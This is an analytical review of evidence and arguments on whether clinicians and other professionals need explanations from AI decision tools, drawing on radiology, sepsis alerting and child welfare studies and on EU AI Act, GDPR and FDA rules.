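Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians learn how well it performs. This is plausible, but it rests on what clinicians expect to happen, since none of the participants' existing decision tools used AI and each interview lasted an hour at most. Experiments on trust have repeatedly found that people's stated attitudes differ from their behaviour, so the conclusion needs testing with people who have used an AI decision tool for months.

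### Radiologists and unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a large US hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Three departments used AI tools that gave results without explaining them. Radiologists made their own judgement first, then looked at the AI's, which differed from their own in most cases.

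| Task | AI's output | What radiologists usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Examined each mark and often revised their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked at the X-ray again but rarely changed their answer |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each area the AI had circled, scrolled through neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. One of them had missed three areas that the AI marked as possible nodules. After checking, he accepted two and rejected the third. The AI gave no reasons for its marks, but they showed him where to look, and he could check those areas himself. This fits Fok and Weld's view that people need an answer they can verify more than they need an explanation of the model.

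But the mammogram tool also showed where to look, and the breast radiologists mostly ignored it. They each read images for over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes per patient, and after years of unhelpful marks they believed checking wasn't worth the time. The bone-age radiologists had more time per case, but all they had to check was one hand X-ray and a book of reference images at one-year intervals, so they couldn't tell how the AI had arrived at "11 years 8 months".

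Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists investigate an AI's result when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when the images are rich enough to examine in several ways. The departments differed in all three respects and used different tools, so observation can't show which mattered most.

An explanation might have helped the radiologists assessing bone age, who wondered aloud whether the AI was looking at the wrist or the fingers. Lebovitz and colleagues found that developers could produce saliency maps for that algorithm, but the hospital had not installed them. The hospital could have tested the maps' value in ordinary work by giving them to half the radiologists. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make an AI's results easier for professionals to use, but not to ensure that professionals make the effort.

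Responsibility also affected how radiologists used the tools. One asked how anyone could trust the machine so much when the radiologist was still responsible for the diagnosis. Even simple cases took longer because the AI gave a second opinion on every case, whereas radiologists asked colleagues for one only when in doubt.

The researchers couldn't tell which department used its AI best, because they had no long-term outcomes for the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist recalled a patient for more images because of an area the AI hadn't marked. A colleague judged the new images benign, which suggests the AI may have been right, but only later follow-up could confirm it. The radiologists rarely got such follow-up either.

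### Sepsis Watch: trust without explanations

In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe how they built Sepsis Watch and introduced it at Duke University's hospital. This deep-learning system estimates every hour whether an emergency patient is developing sepsis. When a score passes 60%, a specialist nurse sees the patient's name in red on a tablet and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat the patient. At that threshold only about one in five alerts was correct, so staff had to accept many false alarms without dismissing the system.

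An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. The Sepsis Watch team tried to prevent the same problem by having a nurse review the alerts and phone the physician.

The team decided not to explain individual scores. It tested the model on the hospital's own patients, then ran it for three months before launch with only a few clinical experts watching. It presented successes and failures at staff meetings, trained nurses one to one, and set up a committee that met monthly to handle complaints. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, designed like a drug label, described how the model had performed and where not to use it. It included a warning that high scores came without reasons.

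Sendak and colleagues defend leaving out explanations by comparing the model to a blood test. Doctors rely on laboratory results without knowing exactly how the test works, because they know how often it is wrong and regulators check it. The comparison supports this choice only if someone tests the model just as thoroughly, and keeps testing it as patients and treatments change.

The need for reasons remained. Nurses began opening the patient's record before phoning a physician so that they could prepare for questions, which the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't. The nurses explained the decision by giving reasons to suspect sepsis in that patient, which were not necessarily the basis for the model's output. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe such work as repairing the social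 arrangements that a new system disrupts. A hospital that adopted the software without nurses doing this work might get a very different result.

Sendak and colleagues also report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted over time, a change that a single-session experiment would have missed. Their evidence comes from usage patterns, 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, but most of the authors had built the system and had an interest in its success. The study shows that staff can accept an unexplained model, but it can't show whether explanations would have added anything, because nobody used a version with them.

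### Child welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examine these "corrective overrides" further in a later paper with almost the same title.

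Workers can catch errors in an algorithm's score because they have other evidence. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a screener considering a report that two parents were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old alone in a filthy house. A visitor had found the house clean and the mother a year sober, but the father said he was using drugs again. A score based mainly on past records could give too much weight to the parents' history and leave out what the visitor saw.

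Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and on particular risk factors. A faithful explanation could help a supervisor judge whether this criticism was sound or an excuse, by showing how much the score depended on old records.

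The Allegheny error study is stronger evidence about behaviour than an interview, because it compares real decisions made with correct and incorrect scores. It shows that professionals can use what they already know to correct some of a tool's errors. But it didn't compare scores with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would help professionals correct more.

### How a trial could measure change over months

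To find out what explanations do in daily work, researchers need a comparison group and enough time for habits to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects of assistance as a whole, but a hospital could measure the same effects for explanations by giving every doctor the same AI advice and varying only whether it came with an explanation.

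Suppose that six months into such a trial, doctors with different histories make the following shares of correct decisions (the figures are invented):

| Doctor's history | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had explanations | 80% |
| Sees explanations for the first time | 84% |
| Has had explanations from the start | 78% |
| Had explanations until now, then lost them | 77% |

The immediate effect is 84 − 80, or a gain of 4 points, which is what a single-session experiment would find. The habituation effect is 78 − 84, a loss of 6 points from repeated use. Together they make up the global effect:

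global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 4 − 6 = −2 points.

In this example, explanations help on the first day but do harm by the sixth month. The skilling effect is 77 − 80, or −3 points, so doctors who lose the explanations at that point do worse than if they had never had them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four. Some doctors always have the assistance, some never do, and the rest start or stop at randomly assigned times. Randomising patient by patient would be simpler but can give a biased answer. A doctor who has seen heat maps for half her patients may assess the other half differently as a result, so her decisions about them no longer show how she would decide without ever having seen one.

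The design needs many doctors because a trial with 12 monthly periods has 24 schedules, and a schedule with only one or two doctors would give very imprecise results. The design also assumes that doctors don't influence one another, which is doubtful in a department where colleagues discuss the software.

Even if researchers found a clear habituation effect, they wouldn't know its cause. Doctors might have come to trust the explanations too much, or they might have stopped reading them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out. A record of which explanations each doctor opened would also help, especially if researchers compared it with how often that doctor followed right and wrong advice.

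## Ethical and legal arguments for requiring explanations

A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant a reason, even if giving one doesn't make its decisions more accurate, and a hospital may owe one to a patient it puts low on a waiting list. If so, the small average benefit of explanations in experiments doesn't settle whether banks and hospitals may use AI without giving reasons.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether explanations are necessary and presented the arguments alongside replies to them. They found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that no argument so far shows that explanations are necessary when a clinician makes the final decision, though some arguments rule out unexplained systems that decide alone.

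### Informed consent

A patient can agree freely to treatment only if she understands what her doctor proposes. If her doctor recommends surgery because a program rated her tumour as aggressive, but doesn't know why the program gave that rating, her agreement may not be properly informed. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect this problem to grow as AI improves. Once an AI is more reliable than doctors, they argue, doctors will have a professional duty to align their verdicts with its, even if its workings are opaque.

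The usual reply is that consent has never required knowing how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients already accept diagnoses of conditions with no known cause, and diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. But not knowing the cause of a disease is different from not knowing the grounds for a diagnosis, since a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can at least tell the patient what she ruled out and how.

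Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a clinician who has information besides the AI's treatment recommendation can explain her own reasoning to the patient, and that one who has none couldn't have assessed the AI's explanation anyway. The first claim doesn't hold when a doctor changes her mind only because of the AI, since she has no reasoning of her own to explain the change. The second is too strong because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found, as the lung radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study did with nodules that the AI had marked.

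Explanations of single outputs leave out some of what a patient needs to know. Suppose a program ranks cancer treatments by expected survival, but the patient would rather live a shorter time at home than a longer time in hospital. A chart of the features behind the ranking won't reveal this mismatch, but telling the patient that the program ranks by expected survival would.

### Contesting a decision

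A program that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose hospital software gives a woman low priority for a scan because her record contains a normal test result that belongs to someone else. She can't point out the mistake unless she learns that the software used that result. The European consumer organisation BEUC likewise argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or wrong decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

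Opponents reply that fairness requires good reasons for a decision and a chance to challenge them, and that a hospital can offer both without explaining its AI tools. Blackman and Veerapen agree, provided that a human makes the decision and the patient can question that person. This works only if the person has reasons besides the software's score, because a nurse who simply follows the score can't tell the patient anything useful for an appeal.

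Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care was overstated. But they accept that where fair procedure matters, people may prefer a readable model even if it is less accurate, the journalist Dave Pearson reports.

Someone appealing against a decision needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the real basis for the decision. Fok and Weld could treat faithfulness as unimportant because a doctor only has to check whether the answer is right. But if a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode and the explanation gives her income as the reason, she will contest the wrong point. Explanation methods also often give different reasons for the same decision, so a bank could pick whichever method gave the least awkward ones.

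### Responsibility for following or rejecting advice

If a clinician follows an unexplained recommendation and the patient is harmed, she may struggle to show that following it was reasonable. If she rejects the advice and it turns out to be right, she can't say what had seemed wrong with it. Some scholars fear that doctors will practise defensive medicine, following the AI's advice to avoid blame.

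Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor's decision should be judged by whether the process behind it was reasonable, since good decisions can have bad outcomes. Evidence that a program performs well helps justify consulting it, and the patient's other findings can justify overruling it. Other scholars compare AI to an MRI scanner, which many doctors rely on without understanding. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors consider them but don't have to follow them.

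The comparison with guidelines is better, but incomplete. A guideline usually specifies which patients it covers, so a doctor can see that it doesn't fit a patient with failing kidneys. A risk score alone doesn't include this information, but developers could provide some of it by describing the patients they tested the model on, without explaining any individual score.

An explanation could make a clinician's legal position worse. According to one analysis that Blackman and Veerapen quote, a doctor who follows a wrong prediction is negligent only if the reasons for departing from it were "sufficiently obvious to a professional". If a heat map highlights a hospital's tag instead of the patient's lung, a radiologist who followed the AI will find her decision harder to defend, even if she had only a few seconds to look at the map.

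### Finding bias

The best-known example of hidden bias is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the model's accuracy on similar records would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in those records had also received intensive care.

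Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen describe as a figurehead for those who put accuracy first, replied in 2019 that the model is biased only if someone uses it to answer the wrong question. It predicts who will die under standard care, not who would die without that care. That is correct, but a developer has to notice the difference, and checking how asthma affects the model's predictions is a good way to do so. The example supports inspecting a model before a hospital uses it more strongly than it supports giving doctors a reason with every prediction.

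Counting errors is usually a better way to find unequal treatment of groups than examining explanations. If a model misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 30% on dark skin, a test on labelled photographs will reveal the gap, while heat maps explaining the model's outputs might look sensible for both groups. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a model with explanations can learn the same biases from its data as one without.

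Counting works only for groups that someone thought to compare. Explanations may not fill that gap, because in Adebayo and colleagues' tests they didn't reliably reveal cues that the investigator didn't already suspect. Relying on users to notice problems isn't safe either. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't judge whether a model was fair, and Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

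### The case for testing instead

London argues more broadly that doctors know too little about causes to insist on explanations. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, which trials eventually showed was false. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to explain harms the patients whose diseases the model misses.

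Blackman and Veerapen put the cost in mathematical terms. If E is the set of explainable models for a task and M is the set of all models for it, then

best performance in E ≤ best performance in M,

because every model in E is also in M. This is true, but it proves less than they suggest. The cost can be zero, and Rudin argues that it often nearly is for tables of meaningful data. Hospitals also choose among models that exist, not the best conceivable ones. And the inequality is no objection to post-hoc explanations, which leave the model's predictions unchanged.

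Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to London that a hospital can demand both testing and explanations. They also think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. Blackman and Veerapen quote another objection, that a drug's effect carries over from a trial to ordinary care more reliably than a model's accuracy does. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor.

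That failure is a better argument for testing a model in each hospital than for explaining its outputs, since a heat map wouldn't have improved the lighting. Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. Developers would still need to be careful, because a pattern that looks implausible to doctors may be a real one they have missed.

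Marzyeh Ghassemi and others raised a different objection in 2021. They accept that explanations can describe broadly how a system works. But they consider explanations of individual decisions unreliable or superficial, according to a summary of press coverage by MIT News. A heat map doesn't show what the model recognised in the highlighted area, so doctors fall back on intuition. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

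Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images, because a doctor can interpret a glucose level but not a single pixel. If the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust that prediction. This could be useful, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, showing clinicians a list of patient features didn't protect them from bad antidepressant advice. Bilodeau and colleagues found that using SHAP to predict how a model would respond to a change was often close to guessing.

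Cinà and colleagues also compare misleading explanations to p-values, which researchers often misuse but haven't abandoned. They recommend better training, which may help, but wrong advice still lowered the scores of the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first experiment.

### Explaining an output or describing a system

People on both sides ask for "transparency", but they often want different information.

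| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which entries in my record raised my score? | An explanation of that score |
| Would correcting an entry change the result? | Running the model again with the correction |
| What did the developers build it to predict? | The system's documentation |
| How often is it wrong for patients like me? | Test results for each group |
| Does it work in this hospital? | Tests on the hospital's own patients |

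General information about a system, like that on Duke's "Model Facts" sheet for Sepsis Watch, provides much of what consent and responsibility require. It is much less useful to a patient who thinks the software got her case wrong.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires both kinds of information. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. The article doesn't require a heat map or a SHAP chart with every result.

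Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out an affected person's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital might be able to comply by describing how staff used a score and why they decided as they did, without explaining how the model computed the score.

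In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

| Article | Systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
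|---|---|---|
| 13 (information for users) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 (human oversight) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 86 (explanation for the person affected) | Not postponed | No right unless the system is also in Annex III |

The law firm COBALT lists medical devices among the products with the later date. Annex III does include software for emergency patient triage, so patients could ask for an explanation under Article 86 if such software ranked them low, but generally not if an AI read their mammogram.

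It is unclear how much practical effect Article 86 has before December 2027. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the postponement doesn't mention this article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet. The Commission's guidelines on classification are also unfinished. They were open for consultation until July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

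Hospitals may keep using some systems outside these rules for years. The Act will generally not cover a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 13 and 14 for medical devices where existing product law protects people equally well.

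### Automated decisions and data protection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation of an individual decision, because the regulation mentions one explicitly only in a non-binding recital. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, noted before the AI Act's adoption that opinion was shifting towards such a right.

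In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people can demand an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

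The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Haag found no average benefit from counterfactuals when people used them to make decisions, but they may still help a customer contest a refusal. If she learns that she would have passed without one unpaid bill, she can check whether the bill was hers. The words "actually applied" also suggest that a plausible account written afterwards would not be enough.

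The ruling applies to fewer cases in medicine, where a clinician usually makes the decision. But the same court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same argument might apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a score, although a lender's use of credit scores may be too different for the comparison to hold.

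### Independent review in the United States

Under US law, explanation helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Decision support software can be exempt only if it serves health professionals rather than patients, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

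The FDA's guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. Much of this describes the system as a whole rather than the reasons for a particular output. A program that reads X-rays also can't meet the conditions for exemption by adding a heat map.

If software fails the review condition, its developer can still seek authorisation for it as a device, and the FDA can then consider evidence that it works, much as London would want. The exemption relies on the more doubtful idea that software needs less outside scrutiny if a doctor can review its reasoning. This makes sense if doctors who can review the reasoning usually catch the errors.

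### Does an explanation make oversight possible?

The experiments don't support that assumption as a general rule. Explanations made people worse at correcting the AI's errors in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments and in Khanna and colleagues' trial with medical students. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires may not be enough to prevent it.

Explanations did help people oversee the AI in the large mazes and in Cohen and colleagues' law school experiment. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores by using other information. In each case, people had something to check the AI against, whether or not it came from an explanation.

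*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether a system meets Article 14. One direct method would be to plant known errors among realistic cases and measure the share that staff correct, with and without explanations. About 100 planted errors in each condition would measure that share to within roughly 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the same few clinicians read them all. This would cost more than inspecting documents, and staff who knew they were being tested would probably check more carefully than usual.
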